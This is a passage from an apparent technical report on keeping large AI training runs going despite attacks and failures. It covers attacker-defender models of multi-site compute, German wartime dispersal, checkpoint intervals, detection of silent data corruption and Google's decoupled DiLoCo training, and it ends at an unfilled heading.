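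All of this assumes that the attacker wants to stop the run. *Protecting Complex Infrastructures Against Strategic Attackers* (Hausken, 2007) separates the economic, human and symbolic value of a target and allows each to differ between the attacker and the defender. Six lightly protected sites suit an attacker who wants publicity, because destroying any one of them is enough. In reliability terms, the sites are a series system against this attacker, but a parallel system against a saboteur, who must destroy all six to stop the run.

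### When the run needs every site

When training runs in lock step, every group of chips waits for the slowest, so a run spread over several sites is a series system, which fails if any one site fails. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that extra sites are free, so an owner with 10 to spend on protection can spend 2.5 on each of four sites. If the attacker spends all 8 of its budget on one of them, the run fails with probability 0.76 when m = 1. If the owner instead spends all 10 on a single site, the same attack succeeds with probability 0.44.

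With m = 1, effort brings diminishing returns, so the attacker does better by spreading it than by concentrating it. Attacking all four sites with an effort of 2 each gives a 0.90 chance that at least one falls. With m = 3, the attacker does better by concentrating on one of the four, which succeeds with probability 0.97, against 0.81 for an even spread. A single site would fail with probability 0.34 when m = 3. Four sites are far worse than one in both cases, and the owner can't tell from the number of sites alone whether to expect a spread or a concentrated attack.

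Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, attributes the attacker's advantage in a series system to substitution. The attacker can switch to whichever component is cheapest to attack, while the defender has to hold them all. In this model each side pays for its effort instead of drawing on a fixed budget. In one example with two components in series, effort costs the attacker twice as much as the defender, and m, which measures how decisive the contest is, equals 1. The attacker still makes a net gain of 26 per cent of the system's value, while the defender keeps 15 per cent. But if m is 2, the attacker can't make a profit and gives up, so a series system is defensible when the defender has a big enough cost advantage and the contest is decisive enough.

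For parallel systems, Hausken shows that the same results hold with the attacker and defender swapped. With two components in parallel and m = 1, a defender whose effort costs twice as much as the attacker's would still have the advantage.

There is a simple formula for how quickly a series system weakens as it grows. In the classical weakest-link game, which Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, take as their starting point, both sides randomise how they spread their budgets, and the defender has to match or outspend the attacker at every one of n nodes. The attacker's relative strength is

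α = nY / X

where Y is the attacker's budget and X the defender's. The defender succeeds with probability 1 − α/2 if α is at most 1, and 1/(2α) if it is higher. With budgets of 10 and 8, the system fails with probability 0.40 when it has one node and 0.84 when it has four. To be as safe with four nodes as with one, the defender needs four times the budget.

In Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn's own version, the nodes stand for types of attack on one system, such as phishing and malware, and some defensive resources work against several types. Suppose an attacker spends 3 units on one type and 1 on another, while the defender has 2 units that work only against the first type and 4 that are fully effective against the second. If those 4 units are useless against the first type, the defender succeeds with probability 0.29. If they are 80 per cent as effective there, the defender can move some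 of them across and succeed with probability 0.38. (The defender's budgets are invented; the other figures are from the paper.) They prove the result exactly for two types of attack. For more types they give upper and lower bounds, which were almost identical in a test with five. Within a single site, this favours security staff and monitoring that can deal with several kinds of intrusion over a barrier that stops only one.

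### When the run needs some of the sites

Many systems lose only part of their output when a site is destroyed. Hausken and Levitin (2008), in *Efficiency of Even Separation of Parallel Elements with Variable Contest Intensity*, examine when it is worth splitting such a system into N equal parts. If the system has no spare capacity and damage is proportional to lost output, splitting doesn't reduce the expected damage even when it costs nothing. One site with a 44 per cent chance of destruction loses 44 per cent of output on average, and so do four equal sites that each have the same chance. An owner who most fears losing everything should still prefer four sites, because the chance of losing them all is only about 4 per cent if the outcomes are independent.

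That comparison assumes the attacker splits its effort evenly across the sites, but a weak attacker may concentrate on one instead. In the earlier case of three sites with m = 3, if the attacker has only 4 units and each site supplies a third of the output, an even attack destroys on average 16 per cent of output, while an attack on one site destroys 28 per cent.

Splitting a system can also make the outcome depend less on the two sides' strength and more on luck, which lowers m. Hausken and Levitin give the example of a factory under attack by imprecise missiles. Small, scattered workshops are harder to hit than one large factory, so luck plays a larger part. This helps whichever side is weaker. If the attacker's budget is 3 and the defender's is 2, lowering m from 2 to 1 reduces the chance of destruction from 0.69 to 0.60. If the budgets are reversed, the same change raises it from 0.31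 to 0.40. Rearranging Hausken and Levitin's condition for the first case shows that the weaker defender should spend up to a third of its budget on the split.

Real sites also differ in size and in how easy they are to defend. *Protection vs. separation in parallel non-homogeneous systems* (Hausken and Levitin, 2009) finds that separation isn't worthwhile when neither the defender nor the attacker has a budget limit and unit costs are equal across elements. Separation can be worthwhile if it makes enough of the elements cheaper to defend, especially the most productive ones. Moving the largest cluster to a place that is easier to guard may therefore help more than moving several small ones.

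Spare capacity changes whether several sites are safer than one, and how much an owner needs depends on k. The following table gives the chance that too few sites survive an even attack. As in the first illustration, the owner has a budget of 10, the attacker has 8, m = 1 and each site costs 1.

| Sites | One needed | Two needed | Three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | – |
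| 3 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.71 |

If the run needs two sites, the owner has to build at least four to be safer than with one site that can do everything. If it needs three, no number of sites is as safe as that single one. A training method that can continue after losing a site turns a series system into a k-of-N one, but the table suggests that tolerating one loss out of four is not enough against an attacker this strong.

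The table assumes that every site costs the same, however small. If two sites are enough, each has to provide only half the required capacity, so it might cost half as much. At that price the best number is eleven, and the chance of failure drops to 0.05. But eleven half-size sites have five and a half times the capacity the run needs, so this result is useful mainly to someone with other work for the rest. In *Separation in homogeneous systems with independent identical elements* (Levitin and Hausken, 2010), whether separation is worthwhile likewise depends on both budgets, the cost of separation, the contest intensity and the demand.

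Owners can also duplicate parts instead of whole sites. Hausken finds that, other things being equal, a defender should duplicate each part of a series separately rather than duplicate the whole series. For example, suppose a run needs a power supply and a cluster of chips, the owner has two of each, and an attacker destroys each one with probability 0.5. If either power supply can serve either cluster, the run survives with probability 0.56. If each supply can serve only the cluster next to it, the probability is 0.44. Connecting both supplies to both clusters is practical within a campus, but over long distances it becomes expensive and gives attackers connections to target.

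### When one cause can disable every site

So far, each site has had its own protection. *Individual versus overarching protection against strategic attacks* (2012) adds a collective barrier that an attacker must get through before reaching any element. To disable the system, the attacker must then destroy every element if the system is parallel, but only one if it is series.

Suppose either of two sites could finish the run, and the owner and the attacker each have 8 to spend on a contest with m = 1. If the owner puts 4 into each site, the chance of total loss is 0.25. If the owner splits the 8 equally among the two sites and a shared barrier, the attacker has to win three contests, and the chance falls to 0.125.

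A shared barrier is an even better choice when the run needs both sites. With 4 at each site, the attacker stops the run with probability 0.75. Putting all 8 into the barrier lowers this to 0.50, and putting 6 into the barrier and 1 into each site lowers it to about 0.38, even if the attacker responds with its best split.

These results hold only if getting through the barrier leaves the attacker with more work to do. A company-wide login system is also a shared barrier, but an intruder who takes it over may cause a common-mode failure. If q is the chance that one cause disables all the sites, and each would otherwise fail independently with probability v, the chance of total failure is

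q + (1 − q) × v^N

The chance of total failure never falls below q, however many sites the owner adds. If q is 0.10 and v is 0.5, the chance is 0.55 with one site, 0.33 with two and 0.16 with four. Adding a fifth site would lower it by only 0.03, to 0.13, while keeping four sites and halving q would lower it by 0.05, to 0.11. Beyond the first few sites, an owner should therefore spend on making them different from one another, for example with separate administrators, software and power supplies, before buying more. Each site that keeps a copy of the model also gives a thief another place to steal it from.

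Against a deliberate attacker, q probably rises with the number of sites, because attacking whatever the sites share becomes more promising than destroying them one by one. The system is then a series system, with the shared service as one link and the whole group of sites as the other.

### German factories under bombing

German industry tried both concentration and dispersal under heavy bombing in the Second World War. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, set up to measure the bombing's effects, published its *Summary Report (European War)* in September 1945.

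Allied bombers attacked the German aircraft industry heavily in the last week of February 1944. According to the Survey, the German air force still accepted more aircraft in March than in January. It accepted 39,807 in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942, before the plants came under attack. Dispersal helped the industry recover, but so did its spare capacity and the fact that bombs often wrecked buildings while leaving the heavy machine tools inside repairable. The figures therefore show that the industry as a whole could survive the attacks, but they are much weaker evidence of what dispersal alone achieved.

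The output lost to dispersal is also difficult to isolate. Machines stood idle while workers moved them, and scattered workshops needed extra tools and supervisors and lost some of the advantages of large-scale production. These losses don't show in the production totals because other changes raised the number of aircraft built, including a shift from bombers to fighters, which take less labour and material. Measuring the losses would require comparing actual output with what undispersed factories could have produced under the same bombing, which nobody could observe.

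Germany relied more on protection at the Leuna synthetic fuel plant, which had a smoke screen and, according to the Survey, the heaviest concentration of anti-aircraft guns in Europe. The Allies attacked it 22 times with more than 18,000 tons of bombs, and its output still averaged 9 per cent of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. Repair crews repeatedly got the plant running again, but the Allies kept bombing it even though its defences made the attacks take more resources.

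The dispersed aircraft industry also depended on a shared supply of fuel. Synthetic plants' output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 in September. Several hundred workshops could keep producing fighters, but the air force couldn't fly them without fuel. In the common-mode formula, Germany had increased N while q stayed high.

Bombing in that war was also inaccurate. The Survey found that only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within the target area, a circle with a radius of 1,000 feet. That fits Hausken and Levitin's argument that small targets make the outcome depend more on luck. Scattering a cluster among smaller buildings would help less against modern guided weapons, although an attacker would still need to find and hit more buildings.

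Dispersal also made production depend more on transport. A factory that had made most of an aircraft in one place became a chain of workshops that sent parts to one another by rail, so a break at any point could stop production. When the Allies attacked the railways, weekly freight loadings in Germany fell from about 900,000 wagons in August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945. The Survey called the attack on transport "the decisive blow that completely disorganized the German economy." A training run spread across several sites would likewise depend on the long-distance data links between them, unless each site could keep working while cut off from the others.

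## How much lost work can checkpoints save?

The operator of a training run can load a checkpoint, if it has survived and is sound, while German repair crews had to rebuild whatever the bombs destroyed. A short calculation gives the best interval between saves, but it assumes that failures are random and that someone notices them immediately.

### How often to save

Suppose that each save holds up training for a time c, and that the run saves at intervals of t. Saving then takes up a share c/t of the time. Failures arrive at a rate λ, and each one destroys half an interval of work on average. The share of time lost is

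c/t + λt/2

More frequent saves raise the first term and lower the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/t² + λ/2, equals zero, which gives

t = √(2c/λ)

At that interval the two terms are equal and the total loss is √(2cλ). J. W. Young published this formula in 1974. Epoch AI later derived it independently for GPU clusters, where λ is the failure rate of one chip times the number of chips.

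Meta's 2024 run to train Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, so λ was about one every three hours. Epoch AI estimated how long a save would take from the size of the model's state. Storing three numbers for each of 405 billion parameters, at four bytes each, takes 4,860 gigabytes. Meta's storage could write 2,000 gigabytes a second, so a save would take about 2.4 seconds. With these figures, the formula gives a save about every 4 minutes and a loss of about 2.1 per cent, half of it from saving and half from repeated work.

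The exact interval matters little. Saving twice or half as often as the formula recommends raises the loss only to 2.6 per cent, but saving every half hour would raise it to about 8 per cent.

The 2.1 per cent excludes the restart itself, which takes the same time however often the run saves. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Meta needed five minutes to load the saved state back into all the GPUs, which would add nearly 3 per cent. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) recounts that J. T. Daly refined Young's formula in 2006 to include recovery time. The refinement lengthens Llama's best interval by about six seconds, but it matters more when saves and restarts are slow. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar correction for a system that fails every hour, takes 30 seconds to save and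 needs 16 minutes to recover. The correction raises the best interval from 7.7 minutes to 9.2.

Real losses vary widely around the average. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that 23 abnormal stops in a 504-GPU run caused an average loss of 0.98 hours each. In one stage of training the saves were 2.2 hours apart, so the average loss was close to half an interval. When operators stopped the run themselves, shortly after a save, they lost only three to six minutes, while two to three hours were lost in some unexpected failures.

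### Copies in memory and live replicas

The loss is √(2cλ), so cutting the time each save takes to a quarter halves it. Writing to storage is slow, so newer systems copy each GPU's state into the memory of other machines in the cluster. Epoch AI calculates that a GPU could send four such copies in 0.32 seconds. At that speed, the loss in the Llama case would fall from 2.1 per cent to about 0.8 per cent.

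ByteDance saves a checkpoint after every training step, sending the copies when the network links would otherwise be idle. In tests by Wan and colleagues on 16,384 GPUs, this slowed training by less than 1 per cent, while a conventional save at every step cut the speed to 43 per cent of normal. Each machine's backup is stored on a machine outside the groups it trains with. This keeps the backup available if ByteDance's system can't quickly tell which machine in a group is faulty and removes the whole group.

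At around 100,000 GPUs, restarting after failures becomes the largest source of lost time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a Meta cluster of that size has a failure every 18 minutes and needs up to 10 minutes to restart all its GPUs together. Just reconnecting 98,000 GPUs to one another takes about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000. A 10-minute restart leaves 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44 per cent, and saving checkpoints more often can't recover the time spent restarting.

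Meta's remedy is to divide the cluster into replicas, each of which holds the entire model. If a GPU fails, only its replica stops, and the others keep training. The repaired replica copies the current state from a healthy one while the rest work on the next step. It then contributes zeros to the combined update and receives the result, which brings it up to date with the others.

Salpekar and colleagues tried this once at full scale, with 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each in four buildings, and calculated that it would raise useful time to 80 per cent. (The printed calculation uses 11/18, but reaching 80 per cent requires 11/12, the speed with one replica missing.) The calculation assumes that the whole run stops for three minutes per failure. In the test, it stopped for about three minutes when a replica failed and for another 100 seconds when the replica returned. With those delays, the calculation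 gives about 72 per cent, which is still far better than 44 per cent. The engineers had worked out two fixes that should cut the total delay to about three minutes, but they had not yet repeated the test.

A live replica can even replace checkpoints. In PyTorch's *Fault Tolerant Llama*, engineers trained a small model on 300 GPUs in 30 groups with checkpointing switched off. When they stopped a group every minute, 1,100 times in all, the run kept 81 per cent of its efficiency. When they stopped one every 15 seconds on average, efficiency fell to 13 per cent, but the model still learned. The method needs at least one healthy group at all times. The experiment guaranteed this because the engineers never stopped one particular group, which they kept running for an unbroken record, but an attacker might stop every group at once.

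### What checkpoints are worth over a whole run

Chip failures come every few minutes or hours. Disruptions that stop an entire run are much rarer, and for those, having a usable checkpoint matters far more than how often the run saves one. In an invented example, a run needs 90 days of work and is disrupted at random, once every 30 days on average. Without a checkpoint, each disruption sends the run back to the beginning, so it finishes only if it goes 90 days without one. The chance of that is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent, so the run will need about 20 attempts on average.

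Epoch AI's more general model gives the expected time to complete a stretch of work W when disruptions come every M days on average and each one destroys the whole stretch:

(e^(W/M) − 1) × M

With W = 90 and M = 30, this comes to about 570 days. With frequent checkpoints and a three-day restart after each disruption, the run takes about 99 days, including 90 days of work and three restarts. The next table varies the inputs. It assumes that no disruption occurs during a restart, and it ignores the short time spent saving checkpoints.

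| Checkpoints | Disruptions stopped by protection | Time to restart | Days to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 570 |
| None | Half | None | 210 |
| None | 15 of every 16 | None | 99 |
| Weekly | None | 3 days | 112 |
| Daily | None | 3 days | 101 |
| Every few minutes | None | 3 days | 99 |
| Every few minutes | Half | 3 days | 94.5 |
| Every few minutes | None | 1.5 days | 94.5 |

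Protection alone would have to stop about 15 of every 16 disruptions to match what checkpoints alone achieve. Even this comparison understates the advantage of checkpoints, because the rows without them assume the run restarts immediately.

Checkpoints also make protection less valuable. Stopping half the disruptions saves about 360 days without checkpoints but only 4.5 days with them. An owner who already saves checkpoints often has much less reason to pay for guards against this kind of disruption, although the guards may still be worth having against theft or the loss of the building.

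Once the run saves checkpoints daily, saving them more often gains less than two days over the whole run. Nearly all of the remaining delay comes from restarting, and how long that takes depends largely on how quickly the owner can find working hardware.

The first row changes completely if the attacker can choose when to strike. A run without checkpoints would never finish if the attacker succeeded once on day 89 of each attempt. If the run saves a checkpoint every four minutes, a perfectly timed strike destroys only two minutes more work, on average, than a random one. The attacker then has more to gain by attacking the saved copies than by timing the strike.

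### When the copies fail together

Copies in the memory of neighbouring machines are the quickest to load, but a power cut across the building erases them all. Spare machines can also run short when many machines fail at once. Wan and colleagues assume that machines fail independently when they decide how many spares to keep ready. They keep four for a job on 1,024 machines, yet they also consider a network switch failure that takes out 32 machines together.

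Recovery takes longer when a failure is more widespread, because the nearest surviving copy is further away. *TierCheck* (2026) describes a system with three layers of copies. In tests, after a software failure, the system fetched a checkpoint from the machine's own memory in about 5 seconds. After the loss of a machine, it fetched one from another machine's memory in just under 10 seconds. After the loss of a rack, it had to use ordinary storage, which took 18 to 20 seconds.

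None of those delays is serious, so an owner can accept a slow last resort. Meta's system keeps live replicas and also writes a checkpoint to remote storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at 20 seconds a step. If all twelve replicas failed together, the run would lose about 17 minutes of work on average, if the storage survived. Some of Meta's network spans several neighbouring buildings, so "remote" storage could still be on the same campus. It would have to be off the campus to survive a fire or a strike on the site.

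Sending copies much further away is practical too. Over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second (an assumed but ordinary figure), Llama's 4,860 gigabytes would take about six and a half minutes. Sending a copy to another region every hour would use about a tenth of the link's capacity, and if the site were destroyed, little more than an hour of work would be lost.

Remote storage can also fail. Over three months, Wan and colleagues counted 1,104 errors in the storage service that ByteDance's jobs used, which was one reason the company kept its working copies in memory. A run needs copies in memory to avoid interruptions from such errors, but it also needs remote copies because a power cut would erase the ones in memory.

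If an intruder can also reach the remote copies, the owner needs an offline copy, such as one on a disconnected storage device. Some storage systems offer weaker protection by preventing anyone from altering or deleting a file before a set date, but this works only if the intruder doesn't gain control of the storage system itself.

The drawback of an offline copy is its age. If staff make one every day, an attack that destroys everything else erases up to a day of work. In the 90-day illustration, suppose that all three disruptions also destroy every online copy, however recent. With daily offline copies, the run still finishes in about 101 days, instead of the 570 it would need with no copies.

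### Damage that nobody notices

The fastest recovery methods don't help against silent corruption, because they rely on the newest copies, which are corrupted first. A system that saves at every step also saves the damage, and a replica that recovers by copying its neighbour gets the same faults back, because the combined update has already spread them between replicas.

Suppose corruption begins on day 40 of a run and nobody notices until day 50, so the operator has to go back to a checkpoint from before day 40. The run loses ten days and about two minutes if it saves every four minutes, or about ten and a half days if it saves daily. The three visible disruptions in the earlier illustration wasted nine days in total, so a single silent one can do more harm than all three.

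Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, prove that the delay in detecting an error doesn't change the best interval between saves. Each error adds that delay to the lost time once, just as it adds downtime, whatever the interval. They were correcting an earlier paper, which had added the delay to the time between failures and so recommended saving less often.

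Saxena and colleagues conclude instead that the interval should be slightly longer than the delay. But their formula rounds the delay down to a whole number of intervals, so a delay shorter than one interval adds nothing to the calculated loss. In reality, the run does useless work until somebody notices the error. With a ten-day delay, an operator following their rule would save less than once every ten days and lose about 15 days per error instead of ten.

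The delay does change how long the operator must keep old copies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a 512-GPU job save every five to ten minutes, keep the last three checkpoints and delete older ones automatically. This schedule works for a crash, which somebody notices within minutes. But if an error goes unnoticed for half an hour, it will have spoiled all three copies, and the run has to start again from the beginning.

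If errors take ten days to find on average, checkpoints need to be kept for much longer than ten days, because some errors take far longer than average to find. If delays follow an exponential distribution, one of the distributions Aupy and colleagues use, 37 per cent of errors will outlast a ten-day retention period. Keeping checkpoints for 30 days reduces that to 5 per cent, and keeping them for 46 days reduces it to about 1 per cent. A saboteur who knows the retention period has a reason to choose damage that will stay hidden for longer than that.

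Keeping every copy for that long would be wasteful. A run that saved Llama's state every four minutes would produce 3,600 copies in ten days, about 17,500 terabytes. The operator could instead keep, for example, every save from the last hour, one an hour for the last day and one a day for 90 days. That makes 129 copies, or about 630 terabytes, and going back to a daily copy would lose at most an extra day of work.

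The operator must also work out which copy is the last good one. Aupy and colleagues point out that the earlier model of delayed detection assumes that someone knows when the error occurred. If a reliable test could tell a damaged copy from a sound one, the operator could test the middle copy, discard half the range and repeat, needing at most seven tests to search 90 daily copies. Without such a test, the operator can't tell which copy to restore, however many the archive holds.

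### How well can operators detect corruption?

A common integrity check computes a short fingerprint of a file when the operator saves it, then computes another before loading and compares the two. As long as an intruder can't also alter the stored fingerprint, the check shows whether someone has altered the file since it was saved, but not whether the model was sound at that point.

Aupy and colleagues consider a stronger arrangement, in which the system verifies the computation immediately before each save. If the check never misses an error, every checkpoint is good and the run never has to go back further than the last one. When checking is quick, the system can check several times per save and catch errors sooner. When checking is slow, it can check only before every fifth save, for example, and treat the checkpoints in between as provisional.

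Real checks miss many cases of silent corruption. In ByteDance's production clusters, the diagnostic tool from NVIDIA, which makes the chips, found only 70 per cent of them, according to Wan and colleagues. Running the test three times would probably find less than the 97 per cent expected if the misses were independent, because some faults appear only under particular conditions, and a test that doesn't recreate those conditions will miss the same fault every time.

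*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* shows how hard such faults can be to detect. All fifteen defective machines had failed a stress test, yet three made no errors in one of the experiments. In another, one machine worked correctly for about 450 steps before its model began to drift. Some had passed their tests before they went into service and became defective in use, so a machine that passes a test at the start of a run may be defective by the third month.

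Software that watches the run does about as well as the diagnostic tool. In *TrainSDC*'s tests, a detector caught 63 per cent of injected errors in one small model and 71 per cent in another. False alarms were rare, at one in 1,628 clean steps, and each would only require repeating a step. The detector caught 78 and 86 per cent of errors that changed 100,000 values, but only 41 and 43 per cent of those that changed ten. Small errors can also do lasting harm, so an attacker would have little reason to make large ones.

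Recomputation is more dependable. Ma and colleagues, who ran the experiments on defective machines, found that a checksum method failed to detect errors reliably. They suggested adding a "shadow" group that repeats the work of one regular group at each step and compares the results. For a run with 128 groups, like Llama's, this would add less than 1 per cent to the computing. The shadow group would check each regular group once every 128 steps, so it would soon catch a machine that makes errors at every step. An error that lasted only one step would have a 1 in 128 chance of being caught.

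Finding the faulty machine takes further time. Wan and colleagues replay a short piece of training on small groups of machines, then regroup the machines and repeat the test. The faulty machine is the one whose group fails both times. With 24 machines in groups of four, two rounds are enough if only one machine is faulty and the fault recurs. ByteDance took 71 minutes on average to resolve incidents in which training produced invalid numbers, a common symptom of corruption.

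Meta's investigations took longer, from several hours to several days. On a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors or silent corruption to seven servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped to enormous values. To find such servers, the engineers built a version of training that always gives identical results from identical inputs, so that any difference between two runs points to a fault. They had to switch off some speed optimisations to do this.

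These delays are far shorter than the ten days in the illustration, but they count only from when somebody suspected a problem. Meta's figures don't include how long the corruption had gone unnoticed before that. This missing time matters because such events may be frequent. Google estimated that one occurred every week or two while it trained its large model Gemini. Most may have been harmless, but if each one had ruined the run's later work and taken ten days to find, the run would have wasted about half of its computing. Shortening the delay from ten days to one would save nine days of work per harmful event, whereas making checkpoints more often would save minutes.

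All of these methods check for machines that compute wrongly. If a saboteur altered the training code or data, healthy machines would produce the same harmful result each time, so a replay would find nothing wrong. To catch that, the operator would have to compare the code and data with copies that the saboteur could not have reached, so an offline archive of both is as important as one of the model.

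## Can training continue across distant sites when one is lost?

If a fire destroys a training site, an archive preserves the run's progress, but the developer still needs other machines to resume it. A developer that trains at several sites already has some. Whether the run can continue on them depends on how the sites share the work, and the usual arrangement requires every site.

In ordinary data-parallel training, each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes part of every batch of text. Adding a site lets the run process more text per step, but it also adds a place where an outage would stop the whole run, because training in lock step needs results from every site.

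As an invented example, suppose eight sites each work 99 per cent of the time and fail independently. All eight work at once only 92 per cent of the time, so a run that needs them all loses 8 per cent of its time. A run that could continue with whichever sites were working would lose only 1 per cent of its capacity.

If losing a site stops the run, the operator can drop that site and restart with the rest. NVIDIA's *Enhancing Goodput in Large-Scale LLM Training with Nonuniform Tensor Parallelism* lists dropping a copy of the model among current methods for coping with lost chips, along with fast restarts from checkpoints and spare machines. If each site has a complete copy of the model, the remaining sites have all they need to restart, but they can do so quickly only if the operator has prepared for this.

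### From occasional updates to independent learners

Google has developed a family of methods that loosen the link between sites. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, set out to train language models on groups of chips with poor connections between them. Each group, or learner, starts with the same weights and takes a number of ordinary training steps on its own data, without contacting the others. It then subtracts its new weights from the old ones, and the system averages these differences over all M learners:

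Δ = (1/M) × Σ (old weights − learner's new weights)

An "outer" optimizer applies Δ as a single large correction with momentum, so it also carries forward part of the earlier corrections. All the learners then restart from the result. For example, if a weight starts at 1.00 and two learners move it to 0.90 and 0.94, the average difference is 0.08. Plain averaging would set the weight to 0.92, while momentum would push it further if recent updates had gone the same way.

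With eight learners, DiLoCo worked as well as synchronous training and needed 500 times less communication. Douillard and colleagues also found that it tolerated learners becoming unavailable during a run. But the learners still wait for one another at each outer update, so one that fails before an update can delay the rest.

DiLoCo also sends the whole model over the network at once, then sends nothing for hundreds of steps. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) evened out this traffic by dividing the model into fragments that synchronize in turn, while the learners keep training. The learners still synchronize on a shared schedule, so this version saves bandwidth but does little to protect the run from disruption.

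Google's next version, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (April 2026), removed the wait. The learners no longer exchange updates directly. After every step, each learner sends a progress update to a central synchronizer, which holds the shared version of the model. When a fragment is due for an update, the synchronizer waits only for a minimum number of learners, called the quorum. It collects the fragment from those that have responded, merges their changes and sends the result to every learner it can reach. The main experiments used 24 fragments, each due once every 24 steps, and a quorum of one learner.

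A quorum of one keeps the run going but could waste the work of learners that are only slightly late. The synchronizer therefore waits a little longer after reaching the quorum, for a period called the grace window. Suppose a step takes 5 seconds and an update may take two steps, or 10 seconds, to come back. If reaching the quorum takes 1 second and merging takes 3, 6 seconds remain, and the synchronizer can wait for most of that time without delaying any learner.

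The Google team tested this with eight learners on two generations of chips that ran at different speeds. Waiting for all eight limited goodput to 84 per cent. With a quorum of one and no grace window, goodput rose to 100 per cent, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace window brought the score back to 37.0 and kept goodput at 100 per cent. Goodput alone is therefore not enough to judge a method, because a run can keep its chips busy and still produce a worse model.

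The synchronizer also gives less weight to learners that have done less work. A learner's weight is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it has processed since the last update, multiplied by its tokens per step. In an invented example, a healthy learner takes 24 steps of a million tokens each. A slow learner that takes 12 such steps gets half the weight. A learner that has lost half its chips and takes 24 steps of half a million tokens gets a quarter, because each of its corrections is based on less text and is therefore noisier.

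Learners' changes also point in almost unrelated directions, so a plain average of eight changes is only about a third as long as each one, and its length varies with the number of learners. For most of the model, the team averages length and direction separately, which keeps the update about the same size when a learner leaves or returns.

A learner that drops out only briefly resumes from its old state and catches up as new fragments arrive. After a long absence, it waits for the next fragment from the synchronizer, which shows how far the run has got. It then requests a copy of the model and optimizer state at that point from a healthy learner. While the copy is in transit, the returning learner stores any new updates and applies them once the copy is complete.

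The rest of the run continues during the transfer, provided that it takes no more than 24 steps, or eight minutes at Meta's 20 seconds a step. The Llama state in the earlier example would arrive in time over a link of 100 gigabits a second, but would take more than two hours over one of 5 gigabits a second. With a modest connection, a site can therefore leave a large run more easily than it can rejoin.

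### Simulated failures on a million chips

To test the method against hardware failures, the Google team wrote a simulator in which each chip fails at random, once a year on average. At that rate, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds on average. When a chip fails, its whole slice (a group of connected chips) leaves the run for a random period.

The team compared several arrangements. Non-elastic training can't continue with fewer chips. Elastic training can, but the whole cluster stops for tens of seconds to reorganise whenever a slice leaves or returns. With several learners, only the affected learner stops. The simulator gave these goodput figures, in per cent.

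| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, non-elastic | 72 | 27 | 18 |
| Data-parallel, elastic | 88 | 58 | 40 |
| Decoupled, 2 learners | 94 | 70 | 54 |
| Decoupled, 8 learners | 98 | 88 | 80 |
| Decoupled, 16 learners | 99 | 93 | 86 |

Eight learners of 150,000 chips each, 1.2 million in total, have the same goodput as one elastic cluster of 150,000 chips, because each learner stops only for its own failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement of the method (Douillard, 2026), compares its goodput of 88 per cent with 27 per cent for non-elastic training. Elastic training, at 58 per cent, is the fairer comparison because Google already has that technique.

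The assumed failure rate is also nearly six times the rate Epoch AI derived from Meta's Llama run. At Meta's rate, a run on 1.2 million chips would have failures about as often as a run on 210,000 does in the simulation, and elastic training would probably reach at least 80 per cent goodput. Decoupling would still help, but much less than in the headline figures.

The team trained its models on about a thousand chips, using a simulator to generate a schedule of failures for a hypothetical cluster of a million. Whenever the schedule removed some of the simulated chips, the real run processed a proportionally smaller batch. The goodput figures are therefore calculated, but the test scores were measured on models that were actually trained.

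Those scores changed little. The team trained a model of 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, with failures at the rate expected for 1.2 million chips. With eight learners, it averaged 69.8 on text tasks and 58.6 on image tasks, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 with elastic training. A model that uses 2.8 billion parameters at a time did about as well under the same failures as one trained synchronously without failures. The largest models compared had 9 billion parameters and also scored about the same, but that comparison seems to have involved no failures.

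### What one lost site costs

A hypothetical run needs 90 days at eight equal sites, and one site is destroyed halfway through. The work that would have taken all eight sites another 45 days takes the remaining seven 51.4 days (45 × 8/7), so the run ends about 6.4 days late unless the owner replaces the lost capacity. Little of the finished work is lost with the site, because each fragment of its model entered the shared version within roughly the last 24 steps.

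The delay rises faster than the number of lost sites. Losing two sites halfway through delays the run by 15 days, losing three by 27 and losing four by 45. With a quorum of one, the run could in principle continue at a single site, but the second half would take nearly a year. The number of sites the run needs therefore depends on the owner's deadline. If the owner can accept a month's delay, the run needs five of its eight sites at the halfway point.

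A synchronous run that restarts without the lost site also continues at seven-eighths of its former speed. If the restart takes an hour, that run finishes only about an hour later than the decoupled one. Decoupling therefore has little advantage over a well-rehearsed restart when a single site is permanently lost.

Decoupling helps much more against repeated short interruptions. Suppose each of the eight sites loses its connection for one hour a day, all at different times. A synchronous run that waits for each site to return loses eight hours a day, a third of its time. A decoupled run loses at most eight of its 192 daily site-hours, or 4 per cent. An attacker who can cut a cable but not destroy a building would gain far less from attacking the decoupled run.

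### Who trains across sites, and why

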